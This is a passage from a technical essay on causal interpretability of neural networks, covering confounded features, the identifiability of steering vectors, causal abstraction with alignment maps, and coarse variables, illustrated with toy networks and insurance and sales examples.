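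Suppose the invented network also has a third unit, c = R, that no later part of the network uses. Its association with y is 1, but its effect on y is zero. The researcher can't adjust for b, because b and c never differ. Editing the prompt doesn't help either, because any edit that changes one changes the other. The researcher can find out that c has no effect only by setting c directly while b keeps its natural value, and seeing that y stays the same.

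A researcher who can record activations but change only the prompt could treat b and c as one variable without ever making a wrong prediction about prompts. The error would appear when a developer deleted c to change the output.

### When data can fix the features

Researchers in causal representation learning assume that hidden variables produced the data and look for conditions under which they can identify those variables from the data. The usual model is x = g(c), where x is the observation, c is a list of the hidden variables and g is an unknown function.

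Without further assumptions, a learner that has only the observations cannot identify the variables that generated them. Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this result for unsupervised learning in 2019. In the simplest case, a function g generates the data from two independent standard normal variables, c₁ and c₂. Their rotated versions, (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and (c₁ − c₂)/√2, are also independent standard normal variables. A function that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces exactly the same data from the rotated pair, so no amount of data is enough to tell which pair generated it. A similar construction works for any independent continuous variables if the generating function can be any nonlinear function.

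Additional assumptions can narrow the possibilities. A method recovers the variables up to a linear map if it finds Lc for some unknown invertible matrix L. It recovers them up to order and scale if it finds each variable separately, but in an unknown order and unknown units. The difference matters because an unknown linear map could turn a and b into u and v, and so change which features are confounded. Reordering the features does not affect confounding. Rescaling a feature multiplies its effect and its association by the same factor, so it cannot create or remove a difference between the two.

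*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of the stronger kind. The method uses pairs of texts that differ in some but not all concepts, without labels for which ones differ. For each pair, it takes the difference between the two texts' activations and learns to reconstruct it from as few nonzero numbers as possible. Each number multiplies a learned vector, which can serve as a steering vector.

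The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The activation is a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that vary have linearly independent directions, so there are no more of them than coordinates.
- The changes across pairs span every combination of these concepts.
- For each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must between them change every other concept. When several concepts change together, the amounts must also vary freely and not keep to a fixed ratio.

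Under the first three assumptions, a perfect reconstruction recovers the concepts only up to a linear map. With the fourth, sparsity can select the right coordinates, because coordinates that mix the concepts have more nonzero values on average.

The concepts may be correlated, but they must sometimes change separately. In an example from the position paper by Joshi and colleagues, the method cannot recover sentiment and topic separately if every pair that differs in sentiment also differs in topic. In the invented network, the method would need some pairs that differ only in topic and others that differ only in rudeness.

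The condition on amounts also matters. If we draw pairs of prompts at random from the invented network, their activations differ by (1, 1), up to sign, in 32% of pairs, by (1, 0) in 16%, by (0, 1) in 16% and by (1, −1) in 2%. Describing these differences with the true vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), takes an average of 1.00 nonzero numbers per pair, while using (1, 1) and (1, 0) takes 0.84. The sparsest solution therefore has a single concept for "political and rude", although many pairs differ in only one of the two attributes. This happens because the attributes are binary, so they always change by equal amounts when they change together. If the amounts varied freely, the true vectors would still need 1.00 numbers and the alternative would need 1.16. Joshi and colleagues suggest sampling pairs uniformly from a dataset in practice, so this failure could occur with real text.

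They tested the method on final-layer activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. The scores below are mean correlations between learned features and concept labels, where 1 is perfect recovery. GemmaScope is a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and the linear probe used the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
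| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The advantage over GemmaScope is large only in the first row, where each pair of words differed in just one of the two concepts, making the pairs close to controlled comparisons. On the other datasets, the concepts behind each difference are unknown and the assumptions may well fail. In the experiments, the autoencoder also had as many features as the activation has coordinates, whereas the theorem assumes one feature per varying concept. Extra features substantially lowered the recovery score but improved steering.

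Another approach finds the features by grouping prompts according to how the model responds, as Goyal, Daumé and colleagues (2025) do in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*. They assume that the log-probabilities of the groups are linear in the hidden concepts, which lets them recover the concepts up to a linear map and a constant shift. They then assume that, for each concept, changing that concept alone can move some prompt from one group to another. This lets them recover the concepts up to order and scale. In a synthetic test with two concepts and linear mixing, their features had a mean correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for an autoencoder without these constraints. Both representations contained all the information about the concepts, so they differed only in the choice of coordinates.

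These guarantees depend on the variables that the theorem assumes. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that there is no unique causal representation, and that a representation may be identifiable from the available data and still give wrong predictions about new actions. Research on causal abstraction adds a separate test of whether intervening on the network and then translating to the simpler model gives the same result as translating first and then intervening.

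### Confounded or not identifiable

We can ask whether a feature is confounded only if we know which feature we mean and what stays fixed when we change it. If the evidence fits several candidate features equally well, the feature is not identifiable, and we do not yet know which one's effect to measure.

Confounding and uncertainty about which features to use can each occur without the other. With two independent normal units and a linear output, neither the units nor their rotated versions are confounded, but we cannot determine from the distribution of activations which pair to use. In the invented network, we can identify (1, 0) and (0, 1) by comparing prompts that differ only in topic or only in rudeness, but a is still confounded. Setting a while holding b fixed reveals a's effect, but it cannot show that a and b were the right features to choose.

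Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that we cannot identify a steering vector from a model's behaviour. For small α, adding αv changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the same matrix of derivatives that Shafran and Geva used. If Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v gives a vector with the same effect. In the invented network, the vectors (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−3, 1) all raise y by 1. That measurement is correct for each vector, so there is no confounding, but we can't use it to determine which vector represents rudeness alone.

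The stated assumptions are mild. The network must be differentiable almost everywhere, the prompts must be varied enough to reveal the trait, and steering must have some effect on the output. But the argument also depends on a nonzero v₀ with Jv₀ = 0, which may not exist because a language model has tens of thousands of output scores and only a few thousand coordinates at each layer. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and the same v₀ would have to satisfy Jv₀ = 0 for all of them.

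Venkatesh and Kurapath support this step by measuring how activations vary over 200 prompts. They find an effective rank of about 60 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 116 and 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, far below the number of coordinates. But a covariance matrix computed from 200 prompts has a rank of at most 199 for any network. It also describes where activations usually lie, not which changes would affect the output, and they acknowledge that they have not verified the connection between the two.

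The main experiment used steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, and added random vectors orthogonal to them. Classifiers then scored the generated text for each trait. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores changed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

The random vectors did affect the output, though. In Qwen, steering moved the next-token scores by a distance of 44 to 113, depending on the trait, and adding an orthogonal vector of equal length moved them by another 41 to 118. In Llama, the ranges were 88 to 206 and 62 to 121. So the experiment shows that a trait classifier may fail to distinguish two vectors. This is a weaker result than the theorem, in which the outputs are the same.

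Even so, a researcher who tests a steering vector only by scoring one trait has little basis for saying that it represents only that trait. More measurements would help. In the invented network, a second output that depended on *a* would separate (0, 1) from (1, 1). Comparing activations on prompts that differ only in rudeness would also pick out (0, 1), without a second output. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare only outputs when they define equivalent vectors, and they leave open whether constraints such as sparsity could identify the right one.

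## Causal abstraction as a test of whether a feature is a causal variable

Researchers who claim that a network computes with certain variables often support the claim with causal abstraction. They write a simpler causal model of the task, state which part of the network's activations corresponds to each of the model's variables, and intervene on both the variables and the corresponding activations. If the simpler model predicts how the network responds, they treat the model's variables as causal variables of the network.

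### The commuting condition

The idea is older than its use on neural networks. In 2017, Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two structural causal models with different variables are consistent descriptions of one system, as a model of individual voters and a model of voting districts might be. Their answer uses two functions. One, τ, translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one. The other, ω, translates interventions. The models are consistent if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

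τ(detailed model after i) = simpler model after ω(i)

In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute.

Rubenstein and colleagues required only that some suitable ω exist. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern derived ω from τ. Under their definition, setting some detailed variables counts as setting a simpler variable to v only if τ maps the detailed states that remain possible onto exactly the simpler states in which that variable is v. They also defined constructive abstraction, in which each simpler variable has its own group of detailed variables and the groups do not overlap. The modeller ignores any detailed variables left over.

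This doesn't suit networks very well, because several features often share the same units. Geiger and colleagues therefore let the researcher change coordinates first. An invertible function re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, which the researcher assigns to variables. To intervene, the researcher changes some of the new coordinates and converts the result back into an activation. The alignment map then consists of this function and the assignment.

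Geiger and colleagues prove that rewriting a causal model in new coordinates with any invertible function satisfies the commuting condition. In the invented network, the units a and b therefore pass the test, and so do u (half their sum) and v (half their difference). The test can show that a simpler model is wrong, but several models with different variables can all be right.

### Swapping a partial sum

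Suppose a network adds three digits, x, y and z, and a researcher suspects that it first computes s = x + y and then adds z. One hidden layer has two units, h₁ = x + y + z and h₂ = x + y − z, and the output is h₁.

The researcher can test the suspicion with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching checked against the simpler model's prediction. If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 8), s is 9 on the source in the simpler model. Setting s to 9 on the base gives 9 + 3 = 12. The network should therefore also output 12 when the researcher replaces the part of the base activation that holds s with the same part of the source activation.

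| Part swapped | Base value | Source value | New (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 6 | 17 | (17, 0) | 17 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | (6, 1) | 6 |
| (h₁ + h₂)/2, with (h₁ − h₂)/2 held fixed | 3 | 9 | (12, 6) | 12 |

Neither unit holds s by itself, but the third swap gives the predicted answer. The network would also produce the new activation without a swap, on the input (4, 5, 3). In a real network, a swap may create a state that no input produces.

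Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, in which the network's output matches the simpler model's. Here it is 100%. If the base and source are always the same input, this accuracy is just the share of inputs on which the two models give the same answer.

A causal model that gives the right outputs can still fail the test. Suppose another researcher thinks that the network computes y + z first and then adds x. Swapping (h₁ − h₂)/2, which holds z, gives the predicted output only when the base and source have the same y, which happens in one random pair in ten. No other alignment at this layer can succeed on every pair, because the layer doesn't preserve x and y separately. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activation, so the network must give the same output for both after any given swap, but this causal model predicts different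 outputs for them.

### Learning the coordinates

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which direction might hold a partial sum. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and others introduced in 2023, looks for it by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer and a simpler model, and decide how many of the new coordinates each variable gets.
2. Start with an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activation without stretching it.
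3. Pick a base and a source input, and use the simpler model to compute the output that should follow the swap.
4. Multiply both activations by the matrix, swap the chosen coordinates, undo the multiplication, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Adjust the matrix, but not the network's weights, to make the predicted output more likely.
6. After many repetitions, measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

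In the addition example, the search should find the direction (1, 1), since moving along it changes s and leaves z alone.

The search is trained only on the final output, so it selects coordinates that make that output match the simpler model's predictions. A high score is informative only if the search could have failed to find such coordinates.

### Common causes in the simpler model

Two variables in the simpler model can have a common cause. If that cause is also a variable in the model, the researcher can adjust for it, provided positivity holds. If it is missing from the model, causal diagrams connect the two variables with a double-headed arrow, or confounding edge.

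Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) prove in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* that, under certain assumptions, the alignment map determines where the confounding edges go. In their example, smoking and air pollution both leave tar in the lungs, and tar causes lung cancer and shortness of breath. A modeller who can't measure tar may want to leave it out. The modeller must then draw arrows from both smoking and air pollution to each outcome, and a confounding edge between the outcomes because tar affects both.

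The modeller could avoid the confounding edge by merging tar with another variable, but this creates other problems. If tar and smoking become one variable, air pollution affects that variable, and the modeller can no longer intervene on the two causes independently. If tar and lung cancer become one variable, lung cancer appears to cause shortness of breath.

The proof uses interventions to detect confounding edges. If X has no direct effect on Y, a confounding edge is present when no intervention on the other variables makes X and Y independent. If X does affect Y directly, a confounding edge is present when P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) differ after interventions on other variables have blocked the indirect paths. Under the theorem's assumptions, a consistent abstraction preserves these equalities and inequalities between distributions, so the two models must have matching confounding edges.

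In the invented network, a and b share a source in the prompt, and b determines y. If the researcher leaves b out of the simpler model, the model has a confounding edge between a and y, which matches their association of 0.6 and a's zero effect on y. If the researcher instead merges a and b into one variable, that variable affects y and the model has no confounding edge, even though the network and prompts are the same.

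The theorem assumes that the causal diagrams have no cycles and that the two models agree about every intervention on the simpler model's variables. Two further assumptions are hard to satisfy in a network:

- **Faithfulness.** Variables must be independent only where the diagram implies it. Deterministic systems often break this rule. In the invented network, y is a copy of b, so a is independent of b given y, although the diagram does not imply this. Similarly, if smoking and pollution completely determined the amount of tar, the two illnesses would be independent given smoking and pollution, and the confounding edge would wrongly imply a remaining association.
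- **Invertible value maps.** The simpler model may group variables but may not give two detailed states the same value. This excludes most features of interest, such as a yes-or-no variable that summarises thousands of coordinates.

Without the second assumption, the simpler model can lose a causal arrow, as Schooltink and Zennaro show with an example. Let X be 1 or 2, let Z be any positive odd number, and let Y = XZ. If the simpler model records only whether Y is even or odd, Z has no effect on the recorded value, so the arrow from Z to Y disappears. A coarse value may also cover states with different effects, and then setting a variable to that value has no single result.

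If the researcher changes coordinates first, the theorem applies to the model in the new coordinates. It determines which of the new variables are confounded, but gives no reason to prefer those coordinates to others.

### Aligning networks with algorithms they do not run

Distributed alignment search originally used orthogonal matrices to change coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the change to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function is allowed, every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs passes the test perfectly, however different its intermediate steps.

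They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes the network prefer it to all the others.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
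- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely give different activations, which supports the second assumption, and Sutter and colleagues prove a similar result for transformers with random weights. The addition network violates the second assumption, which is why the wrong model could fail there.

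The proof builds the alignment map in two steps. The first step sends each activation the network can reach to a vector in which every coordinate identifies that activation, and therefore the input. This is possible because there are only countably many such activations, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. After a swap, the swapped coordinates identify the source input and the others identify the base input, so together they determine what the algorithm would output.

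Second, the inverse map sends this mixed vector to an unused activation from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Such an activation is always available because uncountably many activations lead to each answer. The map is in effect a giant lookup table that performs the algorithm's computation for the network.

A proof that such a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments comparing nonlinear alignment maps (reversible neural networks) with linear ones (orthogonal matrices). In one task, a network receives four vectors and must decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. Trained networks with three layers of 16 units did this with over 99% accuracy. Algorithms that compute one or both equalities as an intermediate step fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones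 when the maps were linear, but fitted all three layers almost perfectly when the maps were nonlinear.

They then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The second task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and later breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", so the answer is Juana. The simpler model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger language models learned the task, but nonlinear maps gave 100% accuracy for untrained models of every size. The fit was worse for the two smaller models after training, perhaps because training made the relevant information harder to extract.

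These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But accuracy stayed around 50%, even with nonlinear maps, for one equality-task algorithm that copies the first vector and computes everything else from the copy. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 swaps, it fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million swaps it never exceeded 55%. A perfect map may exist, but theirs was probably too small to represent it.

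In the language task, the training and test sentences originally shared names. When the test used new names, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. It still worked perfectly on the trained model, where a linear map also did reasonably well.

### Finding whatever confounding one likes

A researcher with unrestricted maps could find almost any pattern of confounding that is compatible with the network's answers. A third experiment by Sutter and colleagues illustrates this, although they did not design it to study confounding. The network has to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each state that a certain pair of vectors is equal. They tested two algorithms:

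| Algorithm | First variable | Second variable | Common cause of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | A and B | B and C | B |
| And-Or | B | A or C | None |

Suppose A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time. In And-Or-And, the answer is always yes when "A and B" is true and yes one time in six when it is false, a difference of 5/6. But forcing "A and B" from false to true raises the probability of yes by only 3/4. The association is larger than the effect because B also affects the answer through "B and C". In And-Or, B's association with the answer and its effect on the answer are both 3/4.

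With large nonlinear maps, both algorithms achieved almost perfect accuracy in every layer of the trained networks. The same layer therefore seems to contain two intermediate variables with a common cause, and also two with no common cause. With linear maps, And-Or did better than And-Or-And, whose accuracy fell towards 50% in the later layers.

A nonlinear map can also change whether the same feature is confounded. In the invented network, let m = a, so m is still the topic. Let d be 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they agree.

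| Prompts | a | b | m | d | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 political and rude | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 400 neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 political but polite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 rude, on other topics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This map is invertible because each of the four states has its own pair of values. In the new simpler model, y is 1 when m and d differ. Every interchange intervention on m or d gives the output this model predicts, so its accuracy is 100%. The model that uses a and b also has 100% accuracy.

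The two models give different effects of topic on y. Forcing a to 1 while holding b fixed does not change y. Forcing m to 1 while holding d fixed gives y = 1 on the 800 prompts with d = 0, and forcing m to 0 gives y = 1 on the other 200. The effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as the association. Since d is 1 on 20% of both political and non-political prompts, m is not confounded. This example is cleaner than the one with u and v, because the whole distribution of y matches and no swap creates an activation that the prompts do not already produce.

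### Whether a restriction on the map is principled

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that the main components of a transformer begin by normalising the activation and multiplying it by a matrix, so they can read a feature that lies along a direction with little further computation. The next layer probably cannot read a feature this way if only a ten-layer network can extract it.

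The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the name task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training. The linear map fitted well only at the end, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument for linear representations. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it too may have supplied part of the solution.

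A test restricted to linear maps will miss features that networks store in other ways. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a helix. A linear map can handle the circle by swapping the whole plane that contains it. The recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues studied in 2024 are a harder case because they store sequences in a fundamentally nonlinear way. For such a network, a low score with linear maps could be a false negative.

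Requiring linearity also does not settle what is confounded. It rules out m and d, but both the pair a and b and the pair u and v pass the test. Requiring an orthogonal matrix excludes some other linear alternatives, such as a with w = b − 0.6a, but which directions are orthogonal depends on the scale of each unit, and we can often change that scale without changing the network's outputs.

Another reply is to judge maps by how well they generalise. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting and suggest that generalisation should play a crucial role in the analysis. In a 2025 philosophical paper on causal abstraction, Geiger, Harding and Icard argued that generalisation and prediction are the best setting for exploring what a system computes. The test with new names supports this view because it distinguished the trained model from the untrained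 one when the original test did not.

But testing for generalisation rules out only maps that memorise. In the equality task, the maps for untrained networks still exceeded 80% on new random vectors. An untrained network can preserve its input well enough for a flexible map to learn to compare the vectors itself, and such a map will also work on new vectors. The map to m and d also generalises perfectly to new prompts of the same four kinds.

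Probes have a similar problem, and some of the solutions apply here too. Arora and colleagues applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal abstraction in 2024. A researcher can also plot accuracy against the complexity of the map, or fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If accuracy is much higher for the trained network, training probably created the relevant structure. But these comparisons are unlikely to distinguish a and b from u and v, because both pairs are simple linear functions of the same activations.

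The class of alignment maps has to be restricted because, as Jørgensen and colleagues argue, no result can refute a model if an action counts as an intervention whenever its results match the model. An unrestricted search for an alignment comes close to this, because it looks for the action that makes the model's prediction come true. If the researcher chooses the class of maps before the search, for reasons unrelated to the score, the model can fail the test. A high score is then evidence for a particular simpler model, which the researcher can use to work out whether a feature is confounded given the other variables in that model.

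## Coarse features and confounding that appears or disappears

When a variable in a simpler causal model has the same value for activations with different effects, setting the variable to that value has no single result, so the commuting condition fails.

Total cholesterol is a standard example from outside machine learning. It is the sum of two types of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and studies of its effect on heart disease have conflicted. In *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) attribute the conflict to the two types having opposite effects, with LDL raising the risk and HDL lowering it. The effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 units therefore depends on which type is added. In 2004, Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines analysed such interventions, which they called ambiguous manipulations.

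The effect has no definite size until someone specifies how the change comes about, as with Zeus's weight gain. Zhu and colleagues show that whether the relation is confounded can also depend on how the change comes about.

### The abstract invariance condition

The condition that rules out this ambiguity is the abstract invariance condition, which Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, try to do without. Let τ translate detailed states into values of the simpler variables, and let f compute what happens next from a detailed state v and outside influences ε. The condition is

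τ(f(v₁, ε)) = τ(f(v₂, ε)) whenever τ(v₁) = τ(v₂)

Two detailed states may share a value in the simpler model only if they have the same effects on everything that model records. Suppose 100 people vote on a law and the simpler model keeps only the number of votes in favour. If the law passes whichever 60 people vote for it, the condition holds. If one person's vote decides whether the law passes, the condition fails because 60 votes in favour can lead to either result.

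*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement with "behavioral causal consistency" in neuroscience and "macroscopic invariance" in statistical physics.

In the invented network, the feature u (half the sum of a and b) fails the condition. It equals 0.5 both for political but polite prompts, where y = 0, and for rude prompts on other topics, where y = 1. This ambiguity arises when a researcher drops v, half the difference between a and b. A model that includes both u and v avoids it, because together they determine a and b.

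### Merging two insurance plans

Xia and Bareinboim illustrate the consequences with two insurance companies that have equal numbers of customers and sell the same three plans. The plans differ in how often a claim is approved.

| | Good cheap plan | Poor cheap plan | Expensive plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of company 1's customers | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Share of company 2's customers | 10% | 40% | 50% |

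The company affects approval only through the plan. For customers with the same plan, knowing the company does not help predict whether a claim will be approved.

Now suppose an analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. Four in five of company 1's cheap plans are good, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, only one in five is good, so the rate is 0.26. So the company predicts approval among customers with cheap plans, a dependence that the detailed model does not have.

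Xia and Bareinboim define projected abstractions to handle such cases. They split the plan into the part that the simpler model records, which is whether the plan is cheap or expensive, and a remainder, which is the particular cheap plan. They treat the remainder as one of the outside influences on approval. Because the remainder's distribution depends on the company, the simpler diagram needs a new arrow from company to approval.

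They also have to define "set the plan to cheap", which they take to mean drawing one of the cheap plans at random, in the proportions found at the customer's own company. The effect is then definite, with an approval rate of 0.74 at company 1 and 0.26 at company 2. They prove that a simpler model built in this way gives the same results as the detailed one for every observation, intervention and counterfactual that the simpler model's variables can express.

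In the new diagram, the company is a possible common cause of plan type and approval. It creates no numerical bias in the original example, because both companies sell cheap plans to half their customers. But suppose company 1 sold them to 80% of its customers and company 2 to 20%, with the same mix of good and poor plans as before:

| | Company 1 | Company 2 | All customers | Adjusted for company |
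|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.644 | 0.5 |
| Expensive | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Expensive plans now appear to raise the approval rate by 0.256, but their actual effect is 0.4. This is ordinary confounding, and backdoor adjustment for the company corrects it. The confounding arose because the analyst merged two of the three plans. In the detailed model, which keeps them separate, nothing affects both plan and approval, so the effect of each plan is unconfounded.

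Xia and Bareinboim give general rules for redrawing a diagram when a variable X violates the condition. Each cause of X gets an arrow to each of X's effects, as in the insurance example. Any two effects of X get a confounding edge between them, because both depend on the part of X that the simpler model dropped. If X already shares a hidden cause with another variable, that hidden cause may now influence X's effects too, so the diagram needs confounding edges connecting both X and the other variable to X's effects. The usual methods for deciding whether data can identify an effect then work on the simpler diagram.

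An experiment with coloured handwritten digits shows why the extra arrows matter. The digit influenced an image, the image determined a colour label, and the simpler model recorded only whether the image was light or dark. A neural model restricted to the original diagram failed to learn the correct effect of shade on the label for a given digit, even with more data. A model with the extra arrow from digit to label became steadily more accurate as data increased and had lower error than one trained on the full images.

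The same pattern could mislead a researcher studying a language model. Suppose an early layer influences the output only through a later one, and the researcher summarises the later layer with a single coarse feature. The early layer may still predict the output when that feature is fixed. It would then look as if a connection skipped the later layer, although the network has no such connection.

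### The same sales, confounded or not

Zhu and colleagues define an intervention on a coarse variable as a choice of distribution over the detailed states that share the required value. They call this choice a micro-realization, and say the coarse variables are confounded if the resulting distribution of the outcome differs from the observed one.

The main example is a pair of identical shops, each selling two products. Suppose the prices are €2 and €4, and the numbers sold, X₁ and X₂, are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. Revenue is then 2X₁ + 4X₂. Both owners want to know how revenue depends on the total number of items sold, X₁ + X₂. In either shop's records, each extra item sold is associated with €3 more revenue on average.

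Owner A sets the total by drawing a combination of X₁ and X₂ from those that normally occur with that total. An extra item then adds €3 on average. This matches the association, so owner A finds no confounding.

Owner B leaves sales of the cheaper product alone and advertises the dearer one until the total is right. An extra item now adds €4. Owner B would write

revenue = 4 × total − 2X₁

and treat −2X₁ as noise. When the total is high, X₁ also tends to be high, so the noise is correlated with the total, and this correlation explains why the association is only €3. Owner B therefore concludes that total sales and revenue are confounded. The two owners have identical records, and each is right about the intervention they carried out.

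More generally, an owner can raise the total by one by changing sales of the two products by Δ₁ and Δ₂, where Δ₁ + Δ₂ = 1. Revenue then changes by 2Δ₁ + 4Δ₂, which can be any number, so the confounding can appear arbitrarily strong. For example, selling ten more of the €4 product and nine fewer of the €2 product raises the total by one and revenue by €22.

Sometimes no suitable model of the totals exists. A third owner stops selling the more expensive product and sets the total using only the cheaper one, so revenue is always exactly twice the total. An equation for revenue in terms of the total and a noise variable can reproduce this only if the noise has no effect. But in the ordinary records, revenue varies among days with the same total, so no such equation fits both cases.

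This use of "confounding" is broader than the usual one, because sales of the cheaper product are part of the total and "common cause" describes a part poorly. Zhu and colleagues defend their definition by treating the total as one coordinate in a new description of the sales. An intervention changes this coordinate and holds the others fixed, and the relation is confounded if the total is correlated with other coordinates that affect revenue. For owner B, the other coordinate is X₁. The total's effect therefore depends on what is held fixed, which is also why u's effect was ambiguous.

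The choice that removes confounding need not be the easiest to interpret. Suppose a company expands into a country where customers buy its products in the usual proportions. Sales of every product rise by the same percentage, so the average price stays constant, and revenue is total sales times that price. A manager would understand this intervention, but total sales and average price are usually correlated, so the relation between total sales and revenue is generally confounded.

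### Real confounding that cancels out

The choice of intervention can also hide confounding that exists in the detailed model. Zhu and colleagues imagine a promotion in which everyone who buys an item at a reduced price also buys one at full price. The promotion then increases both full-price sales and revenue, so it is a common cause of both in the ordinary sense.

Suppose the reduced price is €1 for both products, and all full-price sales happen this way. Each extra full-price item is then associated with €4 more revenue, of which €1 comes from the promotional sale. If the owner raised full-price sales directly, in the usual mix of products and without extra promotional sales, each extra item would add only €3.

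But the owner could instead keep full-price sales of the cheaper product at their average and change only those of the more expensive one. Each extra item would then add €4, and the whole distribution of revenue would match the records. The promotion still affects both full-price sales and revenue, but their relation would look unconfounded because the extra euro from the more expensive product happens to replace the extra euro from the promotion.

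For normally distributed variables and linear equations, Zhu and colleagues prove that a matching intervention exists if the full prices differ and revenue varies at least as much among days with the same total as the promotional income varies overall. The association then correctly predicts the effect of that intervention, but not necessarily of others. Finding the intervention requires knowing the detailed model, and an analyst who knew it would usually have less need of the coarse one.

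### Interventions that keep the natural mix

Owner A's method works much more generally. Zhu and colleagues call it a natural macro-intervention: after setting the coarse variable to x̄, the researcher draws the detailed state x from P(x | x̄), the distribution observed when x̄ occurs by itself. If nothing confounds the detailed state and the outcome, then

P(y | do(x̄)) = Σ_x P(y | do(x)) P(x | x̄) = Σ_x P(y | x) P(x | x̄) = P(y | x̄)

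The middle step can replace do(x) with x because there is no confounding at the detailed level. The coarse relation is therefore unconfounded too, and the researcher does not need to know how the detailed states produce the outcome.

This definition works well for a gas in equilibrium, where the distribution of molecular states is the same whether somebody has measured the volume or set it, so there is an obvious natural mix. Other systems may have several candidate mixes. In the altered insurance example, the approval rate is 0.644 when a cheap plan is chosen in the proportions found among all customers, and 0.5 when it is chosen in the proportions found at each customer's own company. Zhu and colleagues use the second kind of mix when the model includes a variable to adjust for. They prove that backdoor adjustment with coarse variables works if, among cases with the same values of those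 variables, the detailed state is independent of the outcome that would follow from setting it.

The result also depends on the population. If customers' habits change, the natural mix behind each total changes too, and an effect measured last year may no longer apply.

### Three ways to raise u

Zhu and colleagues' definitions also apply to the invented network, although their paper does not discuss hidden activations. For example, a researcher might want to raise u to 0.5 on a prompt that is neither political nor rude, where a, b, u and y all start at 0.

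| Method | Change in (a, b) | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Move a alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Move b alone | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Move both equally | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Copy (a, b) from a random prompt with u = 0.5 | (1, 0) or (0, 1), equally often | 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.5 |

The last row is the natural macro-intervention. A steering vector along (1, 1), which moves both units equally, has a similar average effect. But it puts the network into a state that no prompt produces and gives an output of 0.5, whereas y is otherwise always 0 or 1. Activation patching is closer to the natural intervention if the researcher copies the whole layer and picks the source prompt at random from those with the required value of u.

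Even the agreement on average depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 prompts were political but polite and only 50 were rude on other topics. Copying from a random prompt with u = 0.5 would raise y by 0.25 on average, while moving both units equally would still raise it by 0.5.

Natural interventions make every feature of a complete layer unconfounded, which is a serious drawback for interpretability. If the researcher sets a by copying both units from a random prompt with the required value of a, b changes as well, and the "effect" of a on y exactly equals their association. The "effect" of c on y would also equal their association, even though c is a copy of b that no later part of the network uses.

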